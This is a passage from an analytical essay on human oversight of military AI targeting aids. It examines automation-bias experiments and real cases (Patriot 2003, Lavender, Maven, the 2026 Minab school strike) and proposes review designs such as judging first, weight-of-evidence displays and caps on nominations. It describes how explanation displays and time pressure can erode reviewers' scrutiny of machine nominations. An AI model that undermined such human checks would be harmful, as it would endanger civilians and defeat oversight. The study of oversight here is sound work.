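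Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but too little to see its limits. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single index of AI background. Their model predicted that people with the least background would switch their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle of the index and 16% for those at the top.

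This is the shape they predicted, but it doesn't show that experts catch more errors, because a switch can correct a mistake or create one, and someone who switches less does less of both. A more relevant result concerns people who had done badly in the practice rounds. The share of their switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, was higher among those with more AI background, rising from around 50% to nearly 70%. That suggests better judgment about when to switch. However, only 25 of the 9,016 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so few people were at the top of the scale.

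In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

Those percentages understate the problem because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. Kahn and colleagues also modeled only the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and predicted that cadets would follow the advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets still did better than the civilians, and both groups did far better than the participants in the simulated drone strikes, probably in large part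 because they could look at the aircraft again and compare it with the guide.

A second finding, that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, looks much less secure. The measure counts everyone who did not switch, so it seems to include the many cadets who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers counted a rejection in 229 of those. It is hard to believe that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct suggestions. Kahn and colleagues infer that people are more prone to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice, but they concede that the measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

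Military training may have made the cadets more careful. They study military technology and decision-making, and they were more sceptical of AI than the civilians. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the civilians leaned the other way. But the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots were common. The cadets were all at an American academy, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in the untimed practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. The statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft give only a rough measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training was the cause.

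One difference between cadets and civilians does support the governments that put training before explanation. Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Among civilians the figures were almost the same, 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets apparently used a plain statement about an adviser's record to decide how far to trust it, without any explanation of its reasons. For the truck's reviewer, the equivalent would be a notice on the screen that nobody has tested the classifier in this district.

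### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The study that most resembles the reviewer's work comes from Israel. Shany and Shereshevsky had said that how far people defer to targeting software was an open question, and Shereshevsky has since investigated it with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

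The participants were wary of the software. According to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026), they approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal and ethical writers for assuming it so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. The criticism is fair, because several of the sceptics' arguments depend on reviewers deferring to the software, and this is the largest test so far with people who might make these decisions.

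However, comparing software with officers does not measure overreliance. Suppose reviewers approve 70% of officers' mistaken nominations and 60% of the software's. They are averse to the software but still approve most of its mistakes.

For the same reason, it is unclear whether the explanations helped. If more detail raised approval of the software's mistaken nominations from 60% to 70%, the gap would disappear but wrongful strikes would increase. If it raised approval only of sound nominations, it would be a real improvement. According to the abstract, participants' evaluations were more thoughtful when the system had explainable features, which favours the second possibility. The answer depends largely on whether participants could check the added detail against other sources. Shereshevsky calls the research a single study with clear limitations and urges caution about its findings.

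Because the participants trusted officers more, the way an army passes nominations along also matters. If an analyst forwards the classifier's nomination under her own name, a reviewer who would have been suspicious of the software may accept it as an officer's judgment. The reviewer's suspicion protects the people in the truck only if the reviewer knows that the nomination came from a machine.

Other studies of military decisions look at what people think of AI, which is weaker evidence of how they use it. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey experiment that varied nine features of military AI to see which made American service members more willing to work with it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical dilemmas in a military setting, participants received advice from a robot or a human. Many doubted the robot's moral understanding, and one wrote,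 "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people who defer to a machine may not notice, or may not want to admit it. Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making* reports on British and American trials from October 2025 that tested whether medics would rely on AI when deciding whom to treat first. Those are also life-and-death decisions, but a medic can examine the patient, while the truck's reviewer can't look under the cover.

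### Five features that no study clearly combines

The table compares the main experiments with the reviewer's situation on five features. A dash means that the study's abstract does not mention the feature.

| Study | Soldiers? | Lethal stakes? | Realistic imagery? | Time pressure? | Explanation switched on and off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues | No, students | No | Yes, slides of army terrain | – | Yes, a general account of why the aid errs |
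| *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* | No, students | No | Yes, slides of army terrain | – | – |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No | Yes, simulated missile strikes | No, symbols on aerial photographs | Brief images, but no deadline | No |
| Horowitz and Kahn | No | Only implied | Partly, aircraft with some features hidden | Yes, seven or ten seconds | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | Only implied | Partly, as above | Yes, as above | No |
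| *Black Box Warfare* | Yes | Yes, simulated strike decisions | Yes, a replica of a real system | – | Yes |

No public study clearly combines all five. *Black Box Warfare* comes closest, but nothing in its abstract suggests that participants were under time pressure, which turns many of the reviewer's difficulties into mistakes. The two experiments with a deadline included no explanations, so they can't show whether someone with a few seconds reads an explanation, skips it or takes its mere presence as a reason to agree.

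DARPA could have filled this gap through its explainable AI programme. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the programme, advised developers to evaluate the person and the machine together. It also asked researchers to describe their participants, tasks and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do.

They also saw promise in asking users to predict what an AI will decide, and then interviewing them, to study how people picture the system. A programme that used only such tests could call an explanation successful even if it had improved no decisions. The person reviewing the truck might predict perfectly that the classifier will nominate every covered truck on this road, which would be useful to know, but she would still have to work out which of them carry flour.

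### How soldiers at work might differ

Soldiers differ from the people in these experiments in some ways that should reduce overreliance, and the best supported of these is skill. The cadets were better than the civilians at identifying aircraft and accepted fewer wrong suggestions. This fits the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues that people work well with software when they are better at the task than it is. An analyst who has watched drone video of one district for a year may see that a truck is moving the way farmers' trucks do, but her skill won't help if the only evidence is hidden under a tarpaulin.

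Accountability should also help, at least against wrongful strikes. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research which found that people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. A reviewer who expects to answer for her decisions might therefore reject a nomination when in doubt. The Israeli participants' wariness of strikes with high collateral damage is consistent with this. But a reviewer can become more cautious without judging nominations any better. If she rejected half of them at random, she would approve fewer wrongful strikes but be no better at telling flour from ammunition. Her commander might soon press her to approve more.

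Fear of missing a threat has the opposite effect. The destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how hard it is to distinguish too much trust in a machine from too little. Puscas attributes it partly to the crew's overtrust in the Aegis combat system. Kahn and colleagues cite it as an example of algorithm aversion because, in their account, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Whichever account is right, the crew believed they were about to be attacked. People in that position may trust a machine too much when it indicates a threat and too little when it indicates there is none. An explanation that sets out the evidence for a threat would then reinforce their fear.

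The experiments may also understate overreliance because the advice in them was so often wrong. In the studies of drone strikes and aircraft, the advice was right or wrong at random, but an army is unlikely to deploy a classifier that is wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has accepted 200 correct nominations in a row may come to see checking as a waste of time, and could then accept a mistaken one, such as the flour truck.

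Both experiments were too short to show whether tired reviewers check less during a long shift. The West Point test took a median of 12 minutes, and the drone simulation had 12 rounds. Both also tested only what people do with advice they receive. Kahn and colleagues point out that they could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not alert them. In the truck example, a reviewer would make this error if no detector marked a family walking beside the road and the reviewer therefore never looked for them.

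Rank is the least studied of these influences. Cadets are future junior officers, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and senior officers. Seniority could give a reviewer the confidence to refuse a nomination, or it could put her further from the raw video and make her more dependent on what the software shows her. Kahn and colleagues also note that if standing procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes come from the organisation, not from operator bias. Testing reviewers individually would miss this influence. For example, a reviewer might reject the flour truck when she is alone in a laboratory but accept it in a command post where her superior has already asked twice why the queue is so long.

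Trained reviewers probably accept fewer wrong nominations than the public would, at least when they are rested and can check the evidence. There is much less reason to think that explanations affect the two groups differently. In both experiments that clearly varied the explanation, explanations made people more willing to go along with the machine, and neither experiment showed that people became better at spotting its errors. This is a particular risk for an army whose reviewers start out sceptical, because its commanders may see that caution as a fault, buy explanation displays to overcome it, and count the rise in approvals as a success without learning how many of the extra approvals were mistakes.

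## How much time, information and authority reviewers have in real operations

In a war, commanders set the conditions that researchers set in an experiment: how many cases each reviewer judges, what else she can look at, and what happens when she disagrees with the machine. An explanation can help the person reviewing the truck only if she has time to read it, can check it against evidence from outside the software, and can refuse the nomination. The public record on these conditions is thin and consists mostly of summaries of secret inquiries, journalism that relies on anonymous sources, and short official replies.

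### A time budget for 600 nominations

If four reviewers each work an eight-hour shift and the software sends them 600 nominations in that time, they have 3.2 minutes per nomination. That is enough to watch some live video and read a list of factors, but probably not enough to call the unit that reported the truck's stop at the store, wait for an answer and compare it with newer images. If an independent check of this kind takes ten minutes, the four reviewers can check 192 nominations, about a third, and will have no time to look at the other 408. To check all 600 in the same shift, the army would need 13 reviewers.

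Reading a display uses some of this time budget, but it may show reviewers which nominations most need a check. Suppose 60 of the 600 nominations are wrong and a full check always exposes the mistake. Reviewers who checked 192 nominations at random would find about 19 of the 60. If they first spent 30 seconds reading the display for each of the 600, they would have time for only 162 checks, which would find about 16 mistakes if they still chose at random. The display is therefore worth reading only if mistakes are nearly a fifth more common among the nominations it leads them to check than among all 600. If mistakes were twice as common there, the reviewers would find about 32. If the display made wrong nominations look convincing, they would find fewer than 16.

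The budget also includes no extra time for refusals. If accepting takes one click but each refusal requires ten minutes of written justification, refusing all 60 wrong nominations would take 600 minutes, almost a third of the time available.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of the army's air defence centre. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) explains that the system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. American crews fired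 on 11 targets in the war, and the other nine were missiles.

The crews had little independent information. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that identifies them by answering an electronic challenge, but Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that this kind of identification had performed very poorly throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own headquarters. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly, but an isolated crew could not see this overall pattern.

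Air defence crews also had little time. According to slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004), an Iraqi Al Samoud missile reached its target within three or four minutes of launch, and the crew had to detect, assess and intercept it in that time. Bode writes that automation often leaves air defence operators with nothing useful to do until they suddenly have to act within seconds.

Crews could decline to fire, but this looked far more dangerous than firing. The MIT slides compare thousands of possible deaths from a missed missile with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken launch ten, a crew trying to minimise expected deaths would fire whenever it thought the chance of a real missile was above about 1%. Those figures fit a ballistic missile aimed at a crowded base better than they fit the Tornado, which the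 system misidentified as a weapon aimed at a radar. Even so, crews would have needed strong evidence to overrule the system. The truck's reviewer is usually in a better position because she can often wait and look again.

Their training made refusal even less likely. Hawley writes that earlier tests had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft, but that operator training and procedures did not take this into account. The air defence branch drilled crews in routines, often put inexperienced people in key positions, and encouraged crews to trust the system "without question". The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because developers, trainers and commanders had made the decisive choices years earlier.

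It is not publicly known whether the screens gave any reasons for a classification. The Board considered Patriot's displays poorly suited to the conditions of the war, but its unclassified summary does not describe the displays, and the full report is secret. Suppose a screen had listed "no reply to the identification signal" as a reason for treating the Tornado as hostile. A crew would have found this persuasive unless it knew how often the equipment failed and discounted the reason accordingly.

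The official remedies for Patriot friendly fire mostly concerned authority and information. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army recommended operating the system manually and keeping missile batteries connected. The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

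### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *Lavender* described a system of the same name that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the army depended almost completely on the system in the first weeks of the war, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

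One officer told the magazine that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to confirm that the person was male. The magazine also reported, in a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), that the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. Another officer, quoted by Common Dreams, said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

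Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each it takes about 770 shifts, which 40 officers could complete in less than three weeks. Ten minutes may still be far too short to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group. But if the officers' account is right, the army did not have to limit reviews to 20 seconds just because the list was long. According to Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, the program was meant to remove the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence. A display that made officers stop and think would have worked against that aim.

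The check would also have missed most mistakes, because checking a target's sex can catch a woman marked by the system but not a wrongly marked man. +972 reported an error rate of 10%. If that rate applied to the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them.

The Israeli military disputed the claim that people played only a small part. According to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it confirmed that intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions. This is compatible with a 20-second review, because an officer who approves a target that quickly has still formally made the decision. In this reply, the military did not address the more important allegation that officers approved targets without examining the evidence.

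The reporting does not establish what reasons, if any, Lavender's users saw on their screens. For most of them it may not have mattered, because an officer who has 20 seconds and no duty to ask why the system chose someone can ignore even a good explanation.

### What Maven's users see

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is better documented because the Pentagon has shown parts of it in public. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a map that combines many sources of intelligence. Software finds possible targets in satellite images or drone video and puts a yellow box around each one. A user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch its effects.

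CSIS does not describe Maven showing users why it gave a boxed object its label. The comparisons CSIS describes help users choose how to attack, but not judge whether the object is a lawful target. Users might be able to ask Maven's language models for a rationale, but it might not reflect how the system chose the label. The classified version may show more than the public demonstrations.

Maven's main advantage for a reviewer is access to other evidence. The US command for the Middle East, CENTCOM, connected 179 data sources to it in 2024. A reviewer who doubts a detection in drone video can check radar or intercepted signals on the same map, whereas analysts once had to collect printouts from different terminals. This could cut the ten-minute check to two or three minutes, and at three minutes the four reviewers could check all 600 nominations. But sources on the same map may not be independent,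 so a reviewer could still count one report twice.

CSIS writes that people validate the software's labels and that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement, but its evidence mostly concerns speed and staffing. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about Maven, is less confident. According to GZERO Media (2026), she says that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, and that people's ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. If each check took ten minutes, checking 5,000 targets a day would require about 104 reviewers working eight-hour shifts.

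Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the army wants to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which leaves 3.6 seconds for each. Staff would share the work, and many of the decisions might be routine, such as matching a weapon to a target, but the commander could still not examine the reasons for each one.

### The war in Iran

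On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Over the month, that averaged more than 400 a day, not far below the 600 in the invented budget. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior American officials said that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

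Israel used a separate system. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) reports that, by the Israeli military's count, more than 250 senior Iranian officials had been killed by late March. Reviewers should have much more time per person with a list of that length than with a list of thousands, but a leader's location may be known only briefly.

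The best-documented mistake is the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on the first day. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults. In March, American officials told the press that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and had traced the strike to outdated targeting data. As of July, the administration had not formally accepted blame or released its findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). President Trump said that month that old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

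Whether AI contributed to the error remains disputed. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused it and attributed it to human failure. The newspaper also reported that Claude, the language model Maven used, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. In *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) consider it increasingly certain that Claude identified the school. Their support is weak, since they cite a newsletter and a Guardian article whose headline casts doubt on blaming AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued.

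Even a completed inquiry might not establish what the software showed the reviewer, because the military may not know whether software contributed to the strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about other airstrikes, a military spokesperson said the United States had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific cases.

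Evidence that the building was a school was available, whatever produced the nomination. The school had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school later had public entrances and a sports field that were visible in satellite images, according to Just Security. It also had a website, Air Force Times notes. An analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, The Decoder reports. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Even a faithful explanation display would have presented the school as a naval facility if it drew on that database.

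In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen cites sources who say senior commanders bypassed warnings that information about potential targets was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. On this account, a better database alone would not have prevented the failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts appeared inside the platform where staff develop targets. The Pentagon has not confirmed this account and told CNN only that its investigation was continuing.

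If the account is right, the platform already provided something close to the dated list of inputs that would help the truck's reviewer. The warnings reached people with the authority to stop the strikes, but the strikes went ahead. A junior reviewer who saw the same warning would have had less power to act on it, because a superior might have reinstated the nomination after she rejected it.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the strike at Minab than for one on a moving truck, because a building stays where it is. Before the war began, 21 people could have checked 1,000 fixed targets in a single shift, spending ten minutes on each. Finding the school's website might have taken less time than that. Thorough checks with fresh images would take longer, and the database contained more sites than the military struck on the first day. But the planners chose when to start and how many targets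 to include. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

The reviewers also had less help because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had sharply scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to The Public's Radio. The White House replied that the United States does not target civilians, which does not address whether the military took enough care to avoid hitting them by mistake.

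### Four conditions compared

The table sets out what is publicly known about each case. For Lavender and Minab, several entries rest on anonymous sources.

| Case | Reasons shown for the target | Other evidence available | Time for review | Could the reviewer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Not public | Little, with failed identification signals and weak links to headquarters | Minutes at most, often seconds | Yes, but at the risk of letting a missile through |
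| Lavender, 2023–24 | Not public | Raw intelligence, which officers did not have to examine | About 20 seconds, by one officer's account | Formally yes, by the military's account |
| Maven, public demonstrations | A label and a box, with no reasons described | Many sources on one map | Not public | Yes, since a user selects the target and orders the strike |
| Minab, 2026 | Not public, apart from the reported warnings about old data | Newer images, the school's website and an analyst's note outside the database | Years for the site, but unknown for the final approval | Commanders could, but it is not public whether junior staff could |

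None of these cases directly tests an explanation display, because nobody outside the armed forces knows what reasons the reviewers saw. But the cases suggest that showing reviewers reasons would often have made little difference. Patriot crews lacked other evidence, Lavender's users reportedly had neither the time nor the duty to look for any, and at Minab such evidence either never reached the database or did not stop the commanders.

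### The military case for the software

Supporters of these systems argue that software can give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The argument is strong as long as the same analysts remain, because they could examine each target far more carefully if software did most of the collecting.

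Armies can use the gain to cut as many staff as possible, or they can keep some of those people to do more analysis. In an exercise that CSIS cites as Maven's greatest success, a team of about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. If Cukor's estimate applied to the older cell, its staff did as much analysis as about 60 people working on it full time. The new team could do at most a third of that, so the software would have to do the rest, and a reviewer is supposed to check what the software does. An army that kept 200 people could instead do more than three times as much human analysis as the older cell, with a tenth of the staff.

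So far, commanders seem to have preferred more targets to the slower pace the ICRC advises at certain points. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

A second argument is that several people share the review, so no single officer has to catch every mistake. This works best when their mistakes are unrelated. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Maven helps route strikes through the chain of command for approval. If three people in that chain each miss 30% of wrong nominations, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss fewer than 3%. But if they all consult the same outdated database, they may all miss the same ones. At Minab, repeated reviews did not correct the school's entry. A junior officer may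 also look less hard for reasons to reject a target after seeing that a commander has approved it.

The third argument is that people also kill civilians and their own allies by mistake without AI. An American strike in Somalia in September 2016, the year before the Pentagon founded Project Maven, killed up to 22 friendly soldiers, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Targeting without AI would still involve old data, tired staff and impatient commanders. If officials are right that human error caused the Minab strike, software that compared the database with recent images might have prevented it.

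This shows only that the software could reduce mistakes. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the United States introduced Maven there, and found no evidence that the system reduced it. The rise does not prove that Maven was responsible, because the number of strikes and the way commanders chose them could have changed at the same time. A fair comparison would need the share of strikes that hit the wrong target with and without the software. It would also need the total number of such strikes, because a force that halves its error rate but strikes ten times as many targets makes five times as many mistakes.

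## What a review would need, and how to test whether it works

An army that doubts its explanation display can change what the reviewer sees and when, add a second reviewer, or send each reviewer fewer nominations. It can also measure whether any of these changes helps, without waiting for a wrongful strike.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgments. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with software that explained its advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. The simulated software identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

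Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, participants either had to decide first and could then revise their answer, had to click a button to see the advice, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others had no software.

| | No software | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the software was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
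| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid less than half of the harm that wrong advice caused. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a simple delay. The software was wrong on a quarter of the pictures, so the averages imply that forcing also lowered accuracy on the rest, where its advice was right, from about 72% to 67%, which in targeting would mean more missed targets.

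The group averages only partly support Buçinca and colleagues' conclusion that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. When participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system often, the average was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, which is not a significant difference, though they did find the forcing designs more complex. The main evidence is that people who liked and trusted their system less did better when it was wrong, but this correlation could also mean that people who noticed its errors came to like it less.

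The truck's reviewer could watch ten seconds of unmarked video and record "army", "farm" or "cannot tell" before the label appears. But she would already know that the software had nominated the truck, because it is in her queue. To hide the software's verdict, the army would have to mix in vehicles that the software had not nominated, and adding one for every nomination would double her work.

Deciding first also does not stop people from deferring to the machine afterwards. In the simulated drone strikes, participants answered first and still reversed most of the identifications that the robot disputed, although they could not check their answers. Deciding first can also lead people to underuse good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of the software's advice even though it was more accurate.

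### Evidence for and against several answers

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes software that usually makes no recommendation. The user considers several possible answers, and the software shows the evidence for and against each. Miller argues that explaining a recommendation mostly persuades people to accept it, and that they then stop considering alternatives. Experts, by contrast, tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence on each that remains.

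For the truck, the screen might offer "army transport" and "farm truck". Le and colleagues built a system of this kind using a measure called the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here h is a possible answer and x is a piece of evidence. The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when h is true, and negative if it is less likely. The table uses invented figures and natural logarithms.

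| Evidence | Share of army transports | Share of farm trucks | Weight for "army transport" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered cargo bed | 80% | 60% | +0.29 |
| Stop at the suspected store | 30% | 2% | +2.71 |
| Route passes the cooperative's mill | 5% | 40% | −2.08 |

The weights add up to 0.92, so this combination of evidence is 2.5 times as likely for an army transport as for a farm truck. But if the district has ten farm trucks for every army transport, the odds are 2.5 to 10, and the chance that this is an army transport is only 20%. The weights leave out how common each type of truck is, so the screen would have to show that as well. The sum is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent.

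Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model got half of them wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw its recommendation and the evidence for it chose the same wrong answer 73.9% of the time, compared with 53.3% for people who saw the evidence on all three prices but no recommendation. When the model was right, the second group chose a different answer more often, 24.4% of the time compared with 17.8%. Both groups took about 18 minutes.

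If these rates applied to 100 nominations of which 90 were right, reviewers using the second design would accept about two fewer wrong nominations and reject about six more real targets. An army should prefer that design if attacking a flour truck is at least three times as bad as letting an army transport go. House prices are a poor guide to the exact rates for trucks, but an army could do the same calculation with its own figures.

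A third group saw the evidence for the model's answer without learning which answer it supported. They rejected 41.3% of the right answers, so designers cannot just hide the model's answer and keep the explanation. Showing evidence for every answer can also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and every participant chose that answer, but the true price was high.

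In a later experiment, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme, with help from software that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs.

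What changed was how much evidence people wanted before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true cases from false ones (d′) from the threshold for accepting a case (c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]

H is the share of true cases a person accepts, and F is the share of false cases they accept. Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower c means the person accepts cases on less evidence.

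In the earlier invented example, explanations raised acceptance of right nominations from 92% to 98% and of wrong ones from 60% to 80%. This corresponds to a small rise in d′, from 1.15 to 1.21, and a large fall in c, from −0.83 to −1.45. The display barely improved the reviewers' ability to tell right nominations from wrong ones, but it made them much more willing to accept both.

The threshold also fell among participants who saw recommendations. Compared with people who had no software, it was 0.19 lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower when explanations and signs of uncertainty came with it. Without a recommendation, it did not change significantly. People who knew more about the task were better at telling themes apart, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. All the participants were members of the public, so professional analysts may react differently.

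*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that uses pictures of skin to give evidence for and against different diagnoses, so the approach can work with images. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions where the person has time to explore, which a reviewer with fifteen seconds does not have.

### Old data, second reviewers and shorter queues

Displays of uncertainty have weaker support. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw the software's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Showing the age of the data gives the reviewer something more concrete to check, but she or her commander can still ignore it, as commanders reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab. A stricter design would hold back any nomination that relies on evidence older than a set limit until someone updates the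 evidence. The limit might be minutes for a truck and months for a building. The army would lose some targets because no drone was free to take a new picture.

A second reviewer helps most if she uses different sources and does not know what the first one decided. Suppose each accepts 30% of wrong nominations and rejects 10% of right ones, their mistakes are unrelated, and an attack requires both to accept. Together they accept only 9% of the wrong nominations, but they reject 19% of the right ones.

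Commanders could also limit the number of nominations per hour. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the limit is six per reviewer per hour, and the four reviewers in the earlier time budget would handle 192 of the 600 nominations in a shift. If 90% of the other 408 are right, the army gives up about 367 real targets and drops about 41 mistaken ones. The loss matters less if the software puts the most important nominations first.

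The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems lists the number of engagements, along with duration and area, among the things states may limit for these weapons. It sets no limit on how quickly people must review target nominations from decision-support systems.

| Design | Cost in time | Cost in missed targets | Acceptance by users |
|---|---|---|---|
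| Judge first | An extra look at each case, or double the cases if the army hides which ones the software picked | Probably some | Users found forcing designs more complex |
| Evidence for several answers | None in one experiment, about 68% more in another | Seven percentage points more right answers rejected | Nearly everyone at one of Miller's talks preferred it, but no one has asked reviewers |
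| Data-age limit | Waiting for new evidence | Targets that nobody can observe again | Probably poor when it blocks urgent targets |
| Second reviewer | Double the working hours | 19% instead of 10% in the example | Commanders may resent the delay |
| Limit on nominations | More per nomination, with fewer nominations | About 367 per shift in the example | Probably popular with reviewers, less so with commanders |

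### A test with planted errors

An army could compare these designs by planting wrong nominations in a realistic exercise and counting how many its reviewers accept.

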